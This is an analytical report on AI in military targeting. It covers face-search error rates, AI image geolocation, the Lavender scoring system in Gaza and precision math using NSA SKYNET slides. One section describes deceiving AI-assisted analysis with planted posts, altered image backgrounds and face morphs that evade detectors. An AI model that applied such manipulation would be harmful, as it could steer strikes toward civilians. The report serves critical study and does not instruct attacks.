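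NIST has also tested a Clearview algorithm from June 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million people. It set the threshold so that 0.3 percent of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match. At that setting, the algorithm failed to find people who were in the gallery in 0.23 percent of searches using front-facing police photographs, 1.7 percent using webcam pictures, 6.6 percent using immigration kiosk pictures and 12.9 percent using profile views. These are good results, but the test did not include battlefield photographs.

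The gallery was also far smaller than Clearview's own. A false positive in 0.3 percent of searches of 1.6 million people is about one false match per 530 million comparisons. Clearview said it had 40 billion images in 2023 and now claims more than 70 billion. At the same rate, a single search of 40 billion images would produce about 75 false matches. This estimate is rough because Clearview may use a stricter threshold, many of its images show the same people, and errors may not grow in proportion to the gallery's size. Still, a good score on a gallery of 1.6 million doesn't establish how well the full service performs.

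The Ukrainian figures don't include the number of wrong names. If each identification came from one search, about two thirds of searches produced a name, which is a lot for wartime photographs. Some of the matches could in principle be checked, because a family that recognises a body confirms the match. Ukraine scanned the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russian soldiers and contacted 582 families, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022). Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that families had claimed a high share of the remains, but Reuters could not confirm this, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*.

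ZME Science cites a US Department of Energy report that found face recognition much less effective on decomposing bodies. BioEdge reports that US armed forces medical examiners had not adopted the technology because professional forensic organizations did not yet accept it. Photographs of living people also became less useful over time. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that Russian troops began to cover their faces even in summer because they knew Ukraine could identify them.

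Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) discusses Clearview's work in Ukraine as part of a broader argument that feeding more personal data into military systems does not reliably make them more accurate, because large datasets often bring more noise and bias, and so more misidentification. Face search supports part of this argument, since a larger gallery is more likely to contain the right person but also contains more strangers who look like that person.

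A Clearview match gives a name and a profile. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. If the face match is wrong, every later finding may be accurate and still concern the wrong person, and a long, consistent file could make the mistake harder to notice. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company, in a dispute over a British fine, argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour.

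### Three kinds of location

An armed force can correctly name someone without knowing where they are. Social media can suggest a location in three ways, which news reports often conflate.

A location tag is a set of coordinates or a place name attached to a post. Coordinates from a phone can be accurate to within metres. But a user may also pick a place name from a list, and can pick a false one. The tag may refer to where the user took a picture or where they uploaded it, perhaps days later.

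A location inferred from an image is an estimate of where the picture was taken. It does not establish when the picture was taken or whether the person who posted it was ever there.

A person's usual area is inferred from their past posts and describes where they tend to be. Even if it is accurate on most days, the person may be somewhere else on the day of an attack.

Researchers have measured the errors in location estimates made from images. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 general-purpose AI models on four collections of photographs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models alongside specialised software. The table gives the best general-purpose model's result on each kind of photograph.

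| Test | Kind of photograph | Within 1 km of the true place | Within a larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Similar to social media posts, mostly with visible text | 61% | Not reported here |
| Grainge and colleagues | Varied photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site | 19% | Not reported here |
| Grainge and colleagues | Street views from around the world | Not reported here | 12% within 100 km |
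| Jiang and colleagues | Varied photographs from Flickr | 24% | 55% within 200 km |
| Jiang and colleagues | Street views from around the world | 7% | 37% within 200 km |

The collections differ, so the table can't show exactly how much the models improved between 2025 and 2026. But the kind of photograph clearly matters a great deal. About 85 percent of the pictures that resembled social media posts contained text, while street views often show an ordinary road. Even the 7 percent for street views is probably too high, because 274 of the 5,000 images had coordinates printed on them.

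Whether these errors are small depends on the purpose. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy protection, counts any estimate within 10 km as a privacy failure, which makes sense if the danger is a stalker learning what city someone lives in. An attack on a building requires far more precision. On the Flickr photographs, the best general-purpose model that Jiang and colleagues tested came within 100 metres for 7.5 percent of images and within 10 metres for about half a percent. Such estimates could narrow an analyst's search, but would rarely be precise enough to identify a specific target.

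In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested models on Korean street views and found that their location guesses were biased towards core cities. In a war, this bias would shift mistaken locations towards places where more people live. Captions that contained location clues raised accuracy substantially, so a post's words can matter as much as its picture.

Jiang and colleagues also found that many older accuracy figures were too high. In four of the five standard collections they audited, most of the test photographs were by photographers whose other work was in the reference material that specialised software learned from or searched. The software could therefore recognise a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When the team removed those photographers from the reference material, one simple method's accuracy at naming the country fell from 70 to 42 percent.

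An estimate of where a picture was taken can turn into a guess about the photographer's usual area. A simple method copies the location of the most similar photograph. Jiang and colleagues found that when that photograph came from 200 to 1,000 km away, it was by the same photographer in 45 percent of cases, compared with an expected 10 percent if authorship made no difference. So when the method was badly wrong, it had often returned another place where the same person had been. An analyst would think the coordinates came from the picture and would not know that they reflected the photographer's past.

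### How a location ages

A correct location starts to go out of date as soon as someone takes the photograph. If a person can move in any direction, the area they could have reached is a circle whose radius is speed times time:

area = π × (speed × time)²

Someone walking at 5 km/h can cover 2.5 km in 30 minutes, so they could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres, roughly a third of Manhattan. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is about 79 square kilometres. For someone driving at 50 km/h, it is nearly 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour.

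Any error in the starting point adds to the radius. If a location estimated from an image is off by up to 1 km, the circle a walker could be in after 30 minutes has a radius of 3.5 km and covers about 38 square kilometres.

These are outer limits, because rivers, walls and roads restrict where people go, and many people stay where they are for hours. Knowing the area a person usually stays in can narrow the search further, but this assumes the person is behaving as usual, which is a poor assumption in a war. There is often also a hidden delay between taking a picture and posting it, which can last hours or years, and travel time has to be counted from when the picture was taken.

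The location given in a post goes out of date sooner for a parked truck, which may move, than for a bridge. The missile launcher in Robert Work's MH17 demonstration, for example, appeared in one picture near the crash site and in another on its way back to Russia.

### The 2015 strike

The 2015 American strike on an Islamic State building shows why this difference matters. General Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, described it in a speech on 1 June that year. He said airmen at Hurlburt Field in Florida were going through social media when they saw "some moron standing at this command" (Air Force Times, 2015), bragging in an open forum about the group's command and control capabilities. The airmen did "some work", and about 22 hours later three guided bombs destroyed the building. Fox News identifies the airmen's unit as the 361st Intelligence, Surveillance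 and Reconnaissance Group.

Carlisle did not use the word "tweet" in the remarks that Air Force Times quotes. The word does appear in the headline of WTKR's *Air Force uses ‘moron’ tweet to track down and bomb ISIS headquarters* (2015), and the strike is often retold as a tweet that led to a bombing. WTKR counts the 22 hours from when the airmen saw the post, so the photograph could have been much older.

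Carlisle didn't explain what the work was. The airmen may have read a location tag, recognised the building from the picture or compared it with surveillance they already had, so it is unclear from his account how much the post contributed. The post gave the airmen "an in", but other intelligence may have supplied most of the evidence, including evidence that the building was a command post.

The man's identity mattered fairly little to the airmen. He could have been using someone else's account, as long as the building was what he said it was. They needed to know what the building was and where it was, and neither had changed by the next day. People chose the target and gave the bombs its coordinates, so this was not an autonomous attack under the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition.

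If the target had been the man, the same post would have been nearly useless by then. At walking speed, he could have been anywhere within 110 km after 22 hours, an area of about 38,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Belgium. He would not have walked that long without stopping, but he could have left by car in the first ten minutes. To attack him, the force would have needed to keep track of him after the post, for example with a drone overhead.

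The people inside the building could also have changed, even though its location had not. A headquarters that held commanders when the man took his picture might have held cleaners or prisoners a day later. In his quoted remarks, Carlisle gives no count of the dead in this strike and doesn't mention any check on who was inside.

### Planted and synthetic posts

So far these errors have been accidental. But once a general has announced that a boastful post led to a bombing within a day, an opponent has a reason to write a misleading one. The post could point to an empty warehouse to waste bombs, to a rival group's headquarters, or to a clinic, where civilian deaths would discredit the attacker. Nothing in Carlisle's account suggests that this happened in 2015, though it would have been easy to try.

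A planted post is dangerous because it can mislead an analyst about both the person and the place. Suppose the analyst has a 90 percent chance of naming the right person and a 60 percent chance of finding the right place. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of getting both right is 54 percent, and evidence that the person belongs in that place is a useful check. But whoever plants a post can choose a face and a place that fit together, so the same evidence can falsely reassure the analyst.

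A real photograph from another year or another war is often enough to mislead an analyst, without any advanced technology. A face search may correctly identify the man in it without revealing that he died long ago. Software can also blend two people's faces into a morph, a single picture that resembles both. Grother notes that detectors work well on morphs from a program they have trained on, but don't generalise to unfamiliar methods. Detection is more reliable with a fresh photograph of the person for comparison, which a border guard can take but an analyst looking at a post usually can't.

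Backgrounds can mislead too. To protect privacy, *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes altering peripheral clues in a photograph so that AI models can't work out where it was taken. Someone could make similar changes to point a model to a false place. Jiang and colleagues instructed their general-purpose models to give coordinates for every picture and never to decline, so these models would presumably return coordinates even for a picture of a street that doesn't exist.

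The people who check such material are also targets. A Russian espionage group went after Bellingcat, the open-source investigators whose work appeared in Work's demonstration, according to Defense One. Fakes also help people who want to dismiss a genuine match, because they can point to the false ones. When Ukraine began to identify dead soldiers by their faces, a Kremlin spokesman answered that there were "too many fakes coming out of Ukraine", SOFREP reports.

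The best protection against a false post is evidence its author couldn't have produced, such as a satellite image or drone footage. Ten accounts that share one picture are still a single source. If a post claims that a building is a headquarters, separate imagery might show guards and antennas there, or children arriving for school. There is usually time to get that evidence for a building, but a person walking at 5 km/h could be anywhere within almost 80 square kilometres after an hour of checking.

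## Scoring people as likely combatants

An armed force can know a person's name and address without knowing whether that person is a fighter. Analysts traditionally judged this one file at a time. An army with records on a whole population can instead use software to give each resident a threat score based on their similarity to people it already considers fighters. The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Most public knowledge of it comes from anonymous officers, and the military disputes their account.

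### From records to a score

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories by comparing them with labelled examples. An email filter, for instance, uses messages that people have marked as spam. A classifier for combatants uses people whom intelligence officers have recorded as members of an armed group.

The software also needs features, which are measurable facts about each person, such as how many known members they phone. During training, it gives more weight to combinations of features that are more common among the labelled people than among everyone else. It then uses these weights to score each person in the whole population. Someone chooses a cut-off, and the software flags everyone who scores above it.

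A combatant score measures how closely a person's records resemble those of people on a list, which doesn't require anyone to define a combatant. The score's meaning therefore depends on who is on the list and why.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that models of this kind give a likelihood instead of a yes or no. People choose the cut-off that turns the likelihood into a yes or no. If a commander lowers it from 80 to 70, more people become possible targets, although none of them has done anything new. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, similarly notes that the threshold for identifying a target affects how well a whole campaign separates fighters from civilians.

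Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a description of this method in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, which normally requires examples of both confirmed civilians and confirmed members of armed groups. In positive-unlabelled learning, the army labels only members and treats everyone else as unknown.

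A model trained this way most directly estimates the chance that a person is on the army's list. To get from there to the chance that the person is a member, the army has to know how complete its list is:

chance of being on the list = chance of being a member × share of all members on the list

Suppose the model gives someone a 12 percent chance of being on the list. If the army has listed 20 percent of all members, that person's chance of being a member is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 percent. If the army has listed 40 percent of them, a person with the same records has only a 30 percent chance. To know which figure is right, the army would have to know how many members there are, including those it hasn't found.

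The formula also assumes that the listed members are typical of all members, which is unlikely. Intelligence services mostly know about members who use phones a lot or hold public positions, so the software becomes good at finding others who do the same, many of them civilians. Human Rights Watch writes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a reasonable criticism when the method is used on a population under surveillance and most of the data is unconfirmed, but it is too harsh for the method in general, which can work well when the known cases are a fair sample.

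### What contacts, groups and posts can show

Contacts are the most obvious feature because fighters need to communicate with each other, but many civilians need to communicate with fighters too. Relatives call them, and ambulance dispatchers take calls from anyone who is hurt. Journalists phone an armed group's spokesmen and follow its channels for work. Where the group also governs, as Hamas does in Gaza, police officers, paymasters and water engineers deal with its members every week.

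It might seem that a better way of counting contacts would solve this. The table compares three imaginary people.

| Person | Contacts in the armed group | All contacts | Share in the armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter in a small, careful cell | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Ambulance dispatcher | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Teenage brother of two fighters | 2 | 8 | 25% |

Counting contacts makes the dispatcher look far more suspicious than the fighter. Using the share instead clears the dispatcher but ranks the teenager first. Information about family ties would help only if the software treated kinship as an innocent explanation for a call. It could just as well learn that brothers of fighters are often fighters, which may be true on average but wrong about this brother.

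Group membership is weaker evidence than a direct contact. It shows that a phone number or account is in a group, but not that its owner reads the messages, agrees with them or chose to join. People use large groups to find out about water deliveries, school closures and air strikes. If one known militant belongs to ten groups of 200 people each, as many as 1,990 other people could have the feature "shares a group with a known militant". Membership in a group of six people who plan attacks together would be much stronger evidence, so the feature means little unless the software also accounts for the group's size and purpose.

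Posts can show what a person said in public, if that person wrote them and the software interpreted them correctly. Posts in another language can be misread twice, first by the program that translates them and then by the program that decides whether they express support for the enemy. Palestinians commonly use "martyr" for anyone killed in the conflict, including a child killed in an air strike. A classifier that treats the word as praise for militants would flag people for mourning their families. Even when a post does praise an armed group and is translated correctly, it shows only the writer's opinion, and most people with an opinion about a war are not fighting in it.

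Some features also change their meaning when a war begins. In 2021, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, published a book about a "target machine" for finding militants. According to Human Rights Watch, the features that could make such a machine flag someone as suspicious include frequent changes of phone or address. In peacetime, these changes might suggest that someone is hiding, but during a bombing campaign people flee their homes, lose their phones and borrow their relatives' phones, so the same feature describes much of the population. A model trained on prewar data would not adjust to this unless someone retrained it.

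### How old mistakes enter new scores

The labels also contain errors. Intelligence officers decide who counts as a known member, and the software has no independent way to check their decisions. Suppose that an army has labelled 1,000 people as fighters, and 100 of them are really rescue workers, who work shifts, call hospitals and travel towards explosions. The software will tend to treat this pattern as a sign of militancy and give higher scores to other rescue workers, including those whom the officers never mislabelled.

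Something like this may have happened with Lavender. GZERO Media quotes a source who worked with the team that trained it as saying that some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff the source did not consider militants. Fortune (2024) reports that the training data also included civil defence workers. Both outlets were repeating the original investigation, so their reports rest on one anonymous account.

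Human Rights Watch also worries about how broadly Israel defines terrorist groups. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. If definitions that broad were used to train the software, it would learn to find activists and charity workers. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and doesn't have evidence that it happened.

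Defenders of automated scoring point out that people are biased too. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion piece supporting Lavender, compares human targeting with racial profiling by American police. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't favour the software, which learns from labels that people assigned. If those people were prejudiced against a neighbourhood or a family, the numerical scores will reproduce that prejudice across the whole population and make it harder to see.

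If an army kills someone because of a high score and then records them as a militant, that record may become a label in the next round of training. The model would then appear to improve, because its predictions would increasingly match records that its own scores had helped create.

### A fictional man who scores seven

Christo is the fictional suspect in a story that Airwars created with the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. His score of seven out of ten was just high enough for the software to class him as a member of the opposing army.

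No single item in Christo's file would justify an attack. His Instagram followers, his Facebook connections, his calls to soldiers and the likes that soldiers gave two of his posts could all have the same cause, such as a cousin who joined the army and introduced Christo to his friends. A hurried analyst may still count them as four separate reasons for suspicion.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the four items is three times as common among soldiers as among other residents. If the items were unrelated, finding all of them together would be

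3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

times as common among soldiers, which is strong evidence. If one cousin explains all four, they count only once, and the right figure is 3. An analyst or a program that overlooks the connection would overstate the evidence 27 times.

Software can avoid this mistake. Airwars mentions decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine the results of many such trees. Both can learn that some signals overlap, but they need enough correctly labelled examples of civilians with a cousin in the army, and a military that labels only its enemies has few of these.

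The size of the town matters too. About 30 percent of Christo's Facebook connections are in the opposing army, but that is close to normal for a man of 30 if a quarter of the young men in his town serve in it. Airwars doesn't compare his connections with those of other men in the town or publish the weight of each item, and the analyst doesn't seem to have this information either.

### What six officers said about Lavender

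The real system became public in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the investigation *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that generated targets.

According to the officers, Lavender was meant to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Before the war, the army had targeted only senior commanders individually at home, and officers had checked each case at length. When the army extended the policy to every member, there were far too many people to check this way, and the software met the resulting demand.

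Lavender rated nearly every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the investigation, *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people, about one resident in 62. This total depended on the cut-off score, so it was not a count of militants. Abraham's sources said that a lower cut-off brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The system also wrongly marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had a phone that once belonged to a militant.

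About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then gave officers general approval to adopt the lists. The check could measure only whether Lavender's results matched the army's own view of who was affiliated, so a ministry clerk whom the files treated as an operative would have counted as a correct result. Even by that standard, a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked on a list of 37,000.

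The officers also described the rules that followed:

- They did not have to examine why the machine had chosen a person, or look at the raw intelligence.
- They typically checked that the target was male, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each.
- For a junior militant, the army at times accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians.
- The air force usually attacked people at home, because they were easier to find there. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, followed their phones and alerted officers when they arrived.

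Having a classifier did not require the army to adopt any of these rules. The army could have used the same scores to decide which files analysts should read first. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that how the army uses such systems comes down to "human decisions". Lavender is a decision-support system, even if the officers treated its output almost as an order.

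### The Israeli military's answer

The military rejects much of this. In a statement quoted in The Conversation, it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet and maintains that a person must always approve an attack. According to an official statement cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), analysts verify that each target meets the criteria of international law and internal directives.

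Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database can store a classifier's scores, and an officer who sees only a table of names and numbers might well call it a spreadsheet. A written directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure do much less. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers both accounts and treats the tools mainly as ways to combine information. It argues that Lavender's recommendations might have been a useful start if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate all 37,000 of them.

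The denial that any such AI exists is harder to accept, because eight months before the war the Unit 8200 officer gave a presentation describing machine learning that rates people on their suspected links to militants. The military could mean that this tool was not Lavender, that it had stopped using the tool by 2024, or that a person makes the final identification, so the software itself never "identifies" anyone.

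The evidence for the main claims is uneven, so it helps to separate them.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 had a tool that scores people, and used it in Gaza in 2021 | The unit's head of AI and data science, as Human Rights Watch reports | An official in a recorded role |
| Sharing a chat group with a militant can raise suspicion | Sariel, in his 2021 book | A named commander, who first published under a pen name |
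| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, with errors in about 10 percent of cases | Officers who spoke to Abraham | Anonymous |
| Officers could adopt the lists without checking the reasons | Officers who spoke to Abraham | Anonymous |
| The training data included ministry staff | A person who worked with the training team | Anonymous |
| Analysts examine every target | The Israeli military | Official statement, without published records |

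People speaking in official roles have supported the claims about such a tool's existence and general design, but the claims about its scale, error rate and loose rules for use rest on anonymous testimony. The officers had reason to fear punishment if named, and six people with direct experience are better evidence than one. Records of how many recommendations analysts rejected would help most to resolve the dispute, but the military has not released any.

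### Later reporting and a language model

Much of the later evidence comes from the same journalist. In September 2026, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The directors had already published some of the testimony in their investigative reports, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of those reports, but it does increase the number of people who describe similar practices. The directors also report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, an error that a better score would not have prevented.

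Academic work on Lavender relies largely on the same reporting. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. Membership and closeness are very different, since a fighter's mother is close to a militant group in almost any dataset, whether or not she is a member. If one number covers both, someone reading it can't tell which it reflects.

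In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, November 2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI removed the army's shortage of approved targets and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. He considers this a greater danger than errors. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, it said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

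Neustein agrees that software removed a bottleneck but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that there was no time for manual work, because Israel's allies wanted a quick end to the war and hostages were in danger. Without Lavender, in her view, the army would have given up on individual targets and flattened whole areas. The figures can't settle this disagreement because they don't show what would have happened without Lavender. Netanyahu's reported reply, "I don't care about targets", somewhat supports Neustein's prediction, while the chief of staff's answer suggests that the lack of approved targets did hold the army back. The 15,000 targets also include buildings, many presumably from a separate system called The Gospel, so they don't measure Lavender's output.

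In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had also trained a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects and could answer officers' questions about people under surveillance. Most of the details came from unnamed former officials, though one former intelligence technologist had discussed the project publicly at a conference. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reports did not establish whether the army had put it into use.

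Such a model could correct some of the mistakes of contact analysis. Software with only call records can't distinguish a dispatcher who sends an ambulance from a commander who gives orders, but software that also analyzes what was said might. The model could also misinterpret a joke or invent a detail, and its fluent summary might persuade an officer more easily than a bare number would. No public evidence links the model to Lavender's scores.

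### How much of the input was social media

Nobody has published the share of Lavender's input that came from social media. Available descriptions suggest that most of the input was phone data and other surveillance data.

Rehak gives the longest list, which includes satellite images, phone locations, camera and drone footage, communication data and metadata, payments, movements, buildings and family relations. None of these is explicitly social media, although "communication data" could include messaging apps. Fortune lists photographs, cellular data, communication patterns and social media connections. GZERO Media mentions social media profiles, but in a general commentary that doesn't explain where the information comes from. Counting categories gives only a rough idea, since one feature may have more weight than ten others.

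The best-known claim about Lavender is that it used WhatsApp groups, but the evidence is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Sariel's 2021 book set out what a target machine should do. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that such a machine could use "hundreds and thousands" of features, and gave membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant as an example. After Abraham quoted the passage, the software engineer Paul Biggar wrote a blog post about Lavender's reliance on WhatsApp, which Arab News then covered. Later Sada Social, a Palestinian digital rights group, said it had found that Lavender used WhatsApp data. Sariel's example came to be reported as a finding about Lavender, though these reports identify no new evidence from inside the system.

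Still, the army plausibly used group membership, since the commander of the responsible unit had recommended it. A seized phone would reveal everyone in its owner's groups, without help from WhatsApp. But accounts of the system mention contacts, locations and call patterns far more often than anything people wrote online. The system reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza, including people who had never posted anything.

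## How often such scores are wrong

Software that scores a whole population mostly scores civilians. If it wrongly marks even a small share of them as fighters, it can mark more civilians than actual fighters. Whether it does depends on what share of the population are fighters, what share of fighters it marks, and what share of civilians it marks. Armed forces rarely publish these numbers and may not know them.

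### From error rates to precision

The base rate, p, is the share of a population who are combatants. Sensitivity, s, is the share of combatants whom the system marks. Specificity, c, is the share of everyone else whom the system leaves unmarked. These three rates determine precision, the share of marked people who are combatants.

A population of N people contains pN combatants, and the system marks spN of them. The other (1 − p)N people are not combatants, and the system wrongly marks (1 − c)(1 − p)N of them. Precision is the number of combatants it marks divided by the number of all people it marks. N cancels out, which leaves:

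precision = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are combatants, a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would mark 27,000 combatants and 48,500 other people. Its precision would be 27,000 / 75,500, or 36 percent. The precision is this low because the territory has about 32 other adults for every combatant.

| Combatants among 1,000,000 adults | Sensitivity | Specificity | Combatants marked | Others marked | Precision |
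|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 90% | 95% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 99% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 99% | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% |

Sensitivity has little effect on precision here. In the first row, identifying every combatant would raise precision only to 38 percent. Specificity matters far more, and a commander can usually increase it by raising the cut-off score, though the system would then miss more combatants.

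But a specificity of 99 percent isn't enough if only 3,000 of the adults are combatants. The base rate can also change during a war. If many fighters die, surrender or leave while the software and cut-off stay the same, a growing share of the names will be wrong.

### What a reviewer can correct

Suppose a reviewer checks everyone the system marked in the first row, and rejects half of the false positives and 5 percent of the real combatants. That leaves 25,650 combatants and 24,250 others. Precision rises to 51 percent, but almost half of the people still on the list are not combatants. To reach a precision of 90 percent without losing more combatants, the reviewer would have to catch about 94 percent of the false positives.

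This assumes that the reviewer can tell combatants from wrongly flagged civilians, which is hard if the reviewer and the software rely on the same evidence. The false positives are the civilians whose records look most like a combatant's, such as a man who often calls a brother in an armed group. A reviewer who reads the same call records will have the same reason to suspect him. If the reviewer rejects 5 percent of each group, the list gets slightly shorter but precision stays at 36 percent.

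A human reviewer can sometimes notice something the software missed in the same records, for example that a suspicious phone number belongs to a hospital. Otherwise, the reviewer needs evidence that the software didn't have. Reviewers also need to be willing to disagree with the software, and people often accept such output too readily.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

A claim that a system is 90 percent accurate could refer to any of the quantities above. In the invented territory with 30,000 combatants, the possible meanings differ enormously:

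- If 90 percent is the precision, nine out of ten people on the list are combatants.
- If it is the sensitivity, the system finds 27,000 combatants, and the number of civilians on the list could be anything.
- If it is the specificity, the system wrongly marks 97,000 people.
- If it is the share of all adults whom the system classifies correctly, it makes 100,000 mistakes, which could be almost entirely false positives.

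The last meaning is the usual one in everyday speech, but it is the least useful here because a program that marked nobody would classify 97 percent of the adults correctly. The system in the first row of the table classifies 95 percent of them correctly, with a precision of 36 percent.

To interpret such a figure, readers need to know what it measures, what cut-off the system used, whether the people in the test resembled the people it now scores, and who decided the right answers. The 90 percent that officers reported for Lavender is closest to precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, as judged by the army itself. Sample size is usually a smaller problem. If the checkers' answers are right, a random check of 300 marked people is enough to estimate a figure of 90 percent to within about three percentage points.

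### SKYNET and 55 million phones

Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) give real error rates for a system of this kind, which is very rare. The slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), date from June 2012 and describe a program called SKYNET that searched for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA knew of a handful of couriers and wanted to find other people in Pakistan who "behave similarly".

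The SKYNET software used phone metadata to score about 55 million phones on 80 features, including travel and calling habits. The American Civil Liberties Union's *SKYNET* (2015), a page about a second set of slides, lists the data as call records and location information, and neither source mentions social media.

To test the software, the analysts trained it on six of seven known couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this for each courier. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. With a cut-off that missed half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. After the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

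In the best-known analysis of these figures, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) multiplied 0.18 percent by 55 million phones and got 99,000 people wrongly labelled as terrorists. For the lower rate they gave 15,000 people, but they used Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million. SKYNET scored only 55 million phones, so the correct figure is 4,400.

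Even 4,400 false positives would be a lot if there were few couriers to find, and the NSA didn't know how many there were. If there were 1,000 and the software found half of them, precision would be about 10 percent at the lower false-positive rate and 0.5 percent at the higher one. In the invented territory, where 3 percent of adults are combatants, a system that missed half of them and wrongly marked 0.18 percent of everyone else would have a precision of 90 percent. The error rates on the slides were low, but couriers were probably far too rare for the results to serve as a list of targets.

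The rates themselves are also uncertain. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that there were too few known terrorists to train or test the model. With seven couriers, finding half means finding three or four. Even if the seven were a random sample, the share of all couriers the model would find could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. But the seven came from one known group, and Ball warned that the model would overlook terrorists unlike those in its training data.

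Ball also objected that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The slides suggest that the NSA mostly avoided this by holding out each courier in turn. The improvement to 0.008 percent is more suspect, because the analysts kept only those additional phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns, and the software also used travel to find couriers. The 0.008 percent figure also represents only eight phones out of 100,000.

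George Danezis of University College London pointed out that the outcome depends on whom the NSA scored. If it scored only people within two calls of known suspects, couriers would make up a much larger share of the group and there would be fewer false positives. If this group had 50,000 people, including 500 couriers, and the false-positive rate were 0.18 percent, 74 percent of the people flagged would be couriers. However, the NSA measured that rate on random Pakistanis, and a suspect's relatives, drivers and business partners behave more like couriers than random people do. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of the non-couriers in this group, only 9 percent of the people flagged would be couriers.

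The slides also show what a false positive can look like. The highest-scoring person who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who regularly met militants for interviews. The NSA's records already listed him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an Al Jazeera employee. The software found the pattern the analysts had specified, but a reporter who travels to meet militants has much the same phone records as a courier, and the software had no feature that could distinguish the two.

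Whether SKYNET selected anyone for attack is disputed. Grothoff and Porup refer to a "final kill list" and suggest that thousands of innocent people may have died. They base this partly on a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". But they admit that they don't know what happened after the software labelled someone. The NSA did not answer their requests for comment.

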